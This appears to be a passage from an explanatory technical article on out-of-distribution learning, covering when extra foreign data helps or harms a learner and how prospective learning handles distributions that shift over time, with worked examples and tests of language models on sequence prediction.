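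Their proof uses two kinds of data point, one common and the other very rare and far from the origin. A larger sample is more likely to contain the rare point, and a single copy can pull the fitted line away from the common ones. If its influence fades too slowly as common points accumulate, the average error rises. Robert Duin had earlier found another exception in Fisher's discriminant itself, whose error can peak when the number of samples is close to the number of input dimensions.

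These exceptions don't affect the one-dimensional derivation, because its cutoff depends only on averages and its variance always falls as target data are added. Loog and colleagues likewise prove that error never rises with more data when a learner estimates the mean of a bell curve of known shape from bounded data. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so a rise in their error isn't necessarily caused by the foreign source. The CINIC-10 experiment therefore included a comparison curve for additional target data.

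For some time, it was unclear how often such exceptions occur in practice. *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022) noted that many practitioners dismissed them as artificial, without evidence that they don't occur in real data. *LCDB 1.1* (2025) later found them on real classification data sets, although rescaling the inputs can sometimes reduce the problem.

### Evidence from other mixtures of data

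De Silva and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had predicted or demonstrated the effect before. But Yang and colleagues had already described it for linear regression in a version of their paper dated August 2021. They studied a model that uses the same coefficients for both sources, up to a scaling factor, and let the number of samples grow in proportion to the number of coefficients p. Let D² be the squared distance between the true coefficients of the sources, n the number of target samples and σ² the noise variance. They found that foreign data

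- always help if D² ≤ σ²p/(n − p),
- help only up to a certain amount if D² lies between the two limits,
- always harm if D² ≥ σ²n/(n − p).

The first limit is the error from using target data alone, so it corresponds to k = 1 in the discriminant example. For known sources, Yang and colleagues also suggested adding foreign data gradually and stopping when performance drops. In 15 text-classification cases, this reduced computation by 65% without lowering accuracy.

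Liu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Expectation Error Bounds for Transfer Learning in Linear Regression*, derive exactly how much weight the foreign data can have and still help. With one foreign source and equal noise, a weight Λ (relative to a target weight of 1) helps exactly when Λ is below 2v/D², where v is the variance of the target-only estimate. If D² is 4v, for example, the weight must be below 1/2. A small enough weight therefore always helps in this model.

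In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) used records from several US hospitals to predict deaths in intensive care. They found that adding another hospital's data could lower accuracy at the original one. They suggest estimating from a small sample how much each hospital differs from the original, then adding data from the most similar hospitals first.

These results make the basic mechanism credible, but De Silva's network experiments are weak evidence about large models. The smallest network had about 120,000 parameters, and the tiny target sets left a lot of variance for OOD data to remove. Experiments on larger language models have since provided some evidence that the choice and amount of OOD data matter. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) examined mixtures of data sets for training language models to follow instructions. The choice of sources in a mixture predicted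 accuracy on a target task better than the number of sources did. Some sources did harm even where the average source helped, and removing them raised accuracy without increasing the total amount of data.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?*, varied the amount of out-of-distribution data directly. They trained a language model with 81.5 million parameters on text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and from six other sources. The Stack Exchange text contained n tokens (pieces of words), with n ranging from about 4 to 20 million. When the amount of other text grew in proportion to n^1.25, the error on Stack Exchange text fell faster than with either data set alone. When it grew in proportion to n^0.75 or n^1.75, the error did not fall noticeably faster.

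Their theory also predicts that only an intermediate growth rate gives this advantage, but the exponent it predicts is below 1, so the agreement is only qualitative. It assumes that the same rule connects inputs to outputs in both sources, which isn't true of the shifted thermometers, whose best cutoffs differ. Wu and colleagues' work therefore supports the idea that the amount of foreign data matters, but it doesn't show that too much of it makes a language model worse than one trained on the target data alone.

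## How does prospective learning change the problem?

In the definitions of weak and strong OOD learnability, and in De Silva's experiments, the training data have no order and the target distribution never changes. Vogelstein's group has also developed *prospective learning*, in which data arrive over time from a distribution that may keep changing, and the learner must prepare for future changes. For example, a clinic might learn that a fever is more likely to mean influenza in January than in July, and use a different cutoff in each month.

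The group gave two papers the same main title. *Prospective Learning*, from 2022, introduces the idea. De Silva, Ramesh, Yang and colleagues added most of the theory in 2024, in the second *Prospective Learning*. In the 2024 version, the learner sees data up to time t and then outputs a sequence of prediction rules h, with one rule h_s for each later time s. Its *prospective risk* is its expected average loss over the whole future, given what it has seen:

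R_t(h) = E[ lim (1/τ) Σ ℓ(h_s(X_s), Y_s) | data up to t ].

The sum runs from s = t + 1 to t + τ, and τ grows without bound. The *prospective Bayes risk* is the lowest prospective risk that any learner could reach with the same data. Because the learner chooses all its rules at time t, it can't use later data to correct them.

### An alternating coin and a Markov chain

Suppose a learner must predict coin tosses. At odd steps the coin shows 1 with probability 0.2, and at even steps with probability 0.8. A learner that ignores time must always make the same guess. If it guesses 0, it is wrong 20% of the time at odd steps and 80% at even steps, for an average of 50%. Guessing 1 gives the same average. A learner that guesses 0 at odd steps and 1 at even steps is wrong only 20% of the time, which is the Bayes risk. It can learn this strategy by counting outcomes separately at odd and even steps.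 In the 2024 paper, a learner that had to detect the changes for itself also approached 20%, though it needed more data.

Some processes are predictable only in the short run. The 2024 example is a *Markov chain*, a process in which the next outcome depends only on the current one. It has two outcomes and repeats the last one with probability 0.1, so the best guess for the next step is wrong 10% of the time. The lowest possible error k steps ahead is (1 − 0.8^k)/2, which is 18% for two steps and about 45% for ten. Prospective risk averages over an infinite future, so the first few steps don't affect it and every learner has a risk of 50%.

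The authors therefore also consider a *discounted* loss, which gives the step k steps ahead a weight of (1 − γ)γ^(k−1). With γ = 0.9, the next step has a weight of 10%, the one after it 9%, and so on. The lowest attainable risk is then

0.5 − (0.1 × 0.8) / (2 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.8)) ≈ 0.357.

A learner can get close to this risk by estimating how often outcomes repeat and predicting forward from the last one it saw. The risk is this high only because the learner must commit to its predictions in advance. If it could see each outcome before guessing the next, it would be wrong 10% of the time.

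### Two ways back to the OOD setting

The 2022 paper treats OOD learning as the special case in which the distribution shifts when observation ends and then stays fixed. All the training data are then OOD data, as in the threshold tasks of Geisa and colleagues.

Prospective learning is equivalent to the classical distribution-shift setting if the distribution of the data changes only once, a condition the 2024 paper gives in an appendix. Elsewhere, the paper requires only that the process have two distinct *marginals*, the distributions of the data at single time steps. That requirement is too broad, because the alternating coin has exactly two marginals but shifts at every step.

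The two theories address different problems even when there is only one shift. Prospective learnability concerns what a learner can do after observing the process for long enough. If the only shift comes at step 1,000, a learner that keeps observing eventually has as many target samples as it needs. A guarantee that depends on continued observation is of no use to a clinic whose records end at the shift. Geisa and colleagues instead fix the number of target samples and let the amount of OOD data grow.

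### What do time stamps add?

The 2022 paper argues that its formulation of shifts is "considerably better than to just appeal to out of distribution learning". The alternating coin supports this claim for shifts that follow a pattern. If the order of the tosses is lost, the pooled data look like tosses of a fair coin, and no learner can do better than 50%.

Time stamps can also supply what the weighted remedy lacked when OOD samples were unmarked. Suppose the thermometers in the discriminant example read 1.6 too high at every odd step and correctly at every even step. For a prediction at an even step, the samples from odd steps are the OOD data. For a prediction at an odd step, the samples from even steps are. The time stamp therefore shows which samples are foreign to the moment of prediction. With 100 samples of each kind and σ = 10, the earlier formulas give:

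| How the learner sets the cutoff for one kind of step | Squared error of the cutoff |
|---|---|
| Pools all samples | 1.14 |
| Uses only samples from the same kind of step | 1.00 |
| Combines both kinds with the best weights | 0.78 |

Without time stamps, the learner can only pool the samples. With fewer than about 78 samples of each kind, though, pooling gives a more accurate cutoff than separating them, because the pooled cutoff varies less. The best weights also depend on the size of the shift, which the learner can't get from the time stamps. The learner can estimate the shift by comparing the two cutoffs, but with 100 samples of each kind the standard error is about 1.4, almost as large as the shift.

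The 2024 paper calculates the benefit for a process of this kind with unlimited data. When μ = 5, a single cutoff has an error of 30.91%, and two alternating cutoffs have an error of 30.85%. The benefit is greater for larger shifts, and if μ = σ = 1 and the shift is 2, the errors are 26.1% and 15.9%.

This advantage disappears if the shift follows no pattern. If records from two hospitals arrive in random order, a learner can't tell from the dates which hospital they came from. If the distribution shifts once, without precedent, the learner can't use the dates to predict the new distribution. In the first threshold task, dating the training samples would not narrow the range of possible target thresholds. If the threshold had risen steadily from 0.5 to 0.6 during training, the learner could extrapolate, but only by assuming that the trend continues.

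The 2022 paper acknowledges this limit. It conjectures that some sequences of distributions are too complicated to learn prospectively, and suggests that the information the past carries about the future could help identify them, but leaves the exact measure to future work. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) also connects learnability guarantees to the structure of the process that generates the data. The claim to improve on OOD learning is therefore sound for predictable shifts. For other shifts, a learner still needs assumptions about how the training and target distributions are related, such as those of Ye and colleagues.

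### "Weak" has a different meaning here

The 2024 paper uses "weak" in the usual sense of beating chance by some fixed margin, not in Geisa and colleagues' sense of doing better than with target data alone. It notes that one could replace chance with the risk of a particular learner, which would bring the two definitions closer.

They also prove that ignoring time can lead to weak learning without strong learning. In their example there are three equally likely inputs. Two of them always keep their labels, and the label of the third flips at every step. A fixed rule can be right about the first two but is wrong about the third half the time, so its error is 1/6. This beats chance but not the Bayes risk of zero. (The proof gives 1/3 because it adds the errors at odd and even steps instead of averaging them, but the conclusion still holds.)

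The paper leaves open whether weak and strong prospective learnability are equivalent. Its own Markov chain example shows that they are not, at least in a trivial sense. Without discounting, every learner has the Bayes risk of 50%, so the process is strongly learnable, but it is not weakly learnable because no learner beats chance. The question remains open for processes whose Bayes risk is better than chance.

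### When minimizing past loss is enough

Ordinary empirical risk minimization (ERM) chooses the single rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. *Prospective ERM* chooses a sequence of rules, one for each time step, and tests each rule on the data from its own step. In the version analysed in the 2024 paper, the learner calculates each sequence's average loss over the first m steps, for every m from some starting point up to t, and picks the sequence whose highest average is lowest.

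They prove that this learner comes as close as desired to the prospective Bayes risk, with probability approaching 1, for any finite family of processes that meets two conditions:

- The learner's set of candidate sequences may grow over time, and the best candidate's risk must approach the Bayes risk.
- The past losses must become a reliable guide to the long-run future loss, for all candidates at once.

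The second condition rules out the hardest part of OOD learning. With the alternating coin, a strategy that was wrong 20% of the time in the past will be wrong just as often in the future. But if a clinic's data end just before an unforeseen shift, a rule with a past error of 5% could have a future error of 40%. The theorem also doesn't give a general number of samples needed. For processes that repeat with a known period, that number provably grows at most in proportion to the period.

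In practice, the learner can be an ordinary neural network that receives the time as an extra input. Vogelstein and his coauthors tested this on CIFAR-10 with four tasks of three to five classes each. The tasks shared the same labels, so label 1 meant a different class in each. The task changed every ten steps, and the cycle repeated every 40. Random guessing had a risk of 0.742. In the paper's plots, the risk of prospective ERM falls toward the Bayes risk, while the risks of three methods that produce a single fixed rule stay far above it.

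The test favored prospective ERM because the network received time as a set of waves with periods of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps, which included the true period of 40. The network's design also mattered, since attaching the time to the input image instead of adding it at a later layer raised the risk by almost 0.2.

A learner can also know the time without knowing the current state. In another experiment, a Markov chain switched between two tasks, and adding time as an input brought no gain, even with a discount of 0.95. For two tasks with opposite labels, the earlier formula gives an attainable risk of about 0.417, compared with 0.5 for a fixed rule. To reach 0.417, a learner must use the most recent task, which it can't determine from the time alone.

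### Endless shifts and shifts the learner causes

In most of the 2024 experiments, the learner had already seen every task it would face later. Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, studied a process whose inputs and labelling rule drift steadily. The distribution changes at every step, so all past data are OOD for every future prediction. A network that received time as powers (t, t², t³ and so on) did best on this process but failed on a periodic one, where a network that received time as waves did best. The designer therefore has to make an assumption about the shift when choosing the time input.

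Their learner also worked when some time steps had no samples and others had several. It needed roughly 250 samples with stored data, and nearly ten times as many when it could use each sample only once.

*Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control* (Bai, Acharyya and colleagues, 2025) allows the learner's decisions to affect its future data. The paper proves that a form of ERM eventually reaches the best possible risk under assumptions like those of the 2024 theorem, but it doesn't establish how quickly. In the paper's experiment, an agent moves along a track of seven cells while rewards alternate between two of them. After 200 warm-up steps, the agent needed about 20 more to learn the best strategy. Standard reinforcement-learning methods took far longer when given the current time as an input, and never found the best strategy without it.

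This extends the theory to shifts that a learner causes, such as spammers changing their behavior to evade a new filter. The experiment tests only part of that, because the agent's moves determine which rewards it sees but don't affect the schedule of rewards, which is fixed in advance.

### Tests on language models

In the 2024 paper, Vogelstein and his colleagues also tested two small language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B. They described a process, showed the models up to 100 outcomes and asked for the 20 most likely next ones. Showing more outcomes did not improve the predictions, even for a biased coin. The researchers did not consider the result definitive. A model might, for example, imitate a typical run of tosses instead of always guessing the more likely side. For a coin that lands on one side 20% of the time, imitation would be wrong 32% of the time instead of 20%. But the models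 were also poor at imitation. When asked to generate 1s with a probability of 0.75, they did so with an average probability of only about 0.5.

Later tests had better results for short-range prediction. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen and Llama models sequences from processes whose unseen state follows a Markov chain. The models' accuracy in predicting the next observation approached the theoretical optimum when the process was not too random and the influence of its past faded quickly.

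In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested language models on games of rock-paper-scissors in which some players followed simple rules, such as copying the opponent's last move. When the models saw the true history before each prediction, DeepSeek's reasoning model was right 93.3% of the time and GPT-5 82.5%. The models had more trouble continuing a sequence on their own when each symbol depended on the previous eight. Most then made much less use of the context, although a simple counting method still worked.

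Neither of these later studies measured prospective risk, which would require the models to make a best guess for each distant step. The processes in both studies also followed the same rules throughout, so the models had to learn a fixed pattern but did not have to anticipate a change in it.
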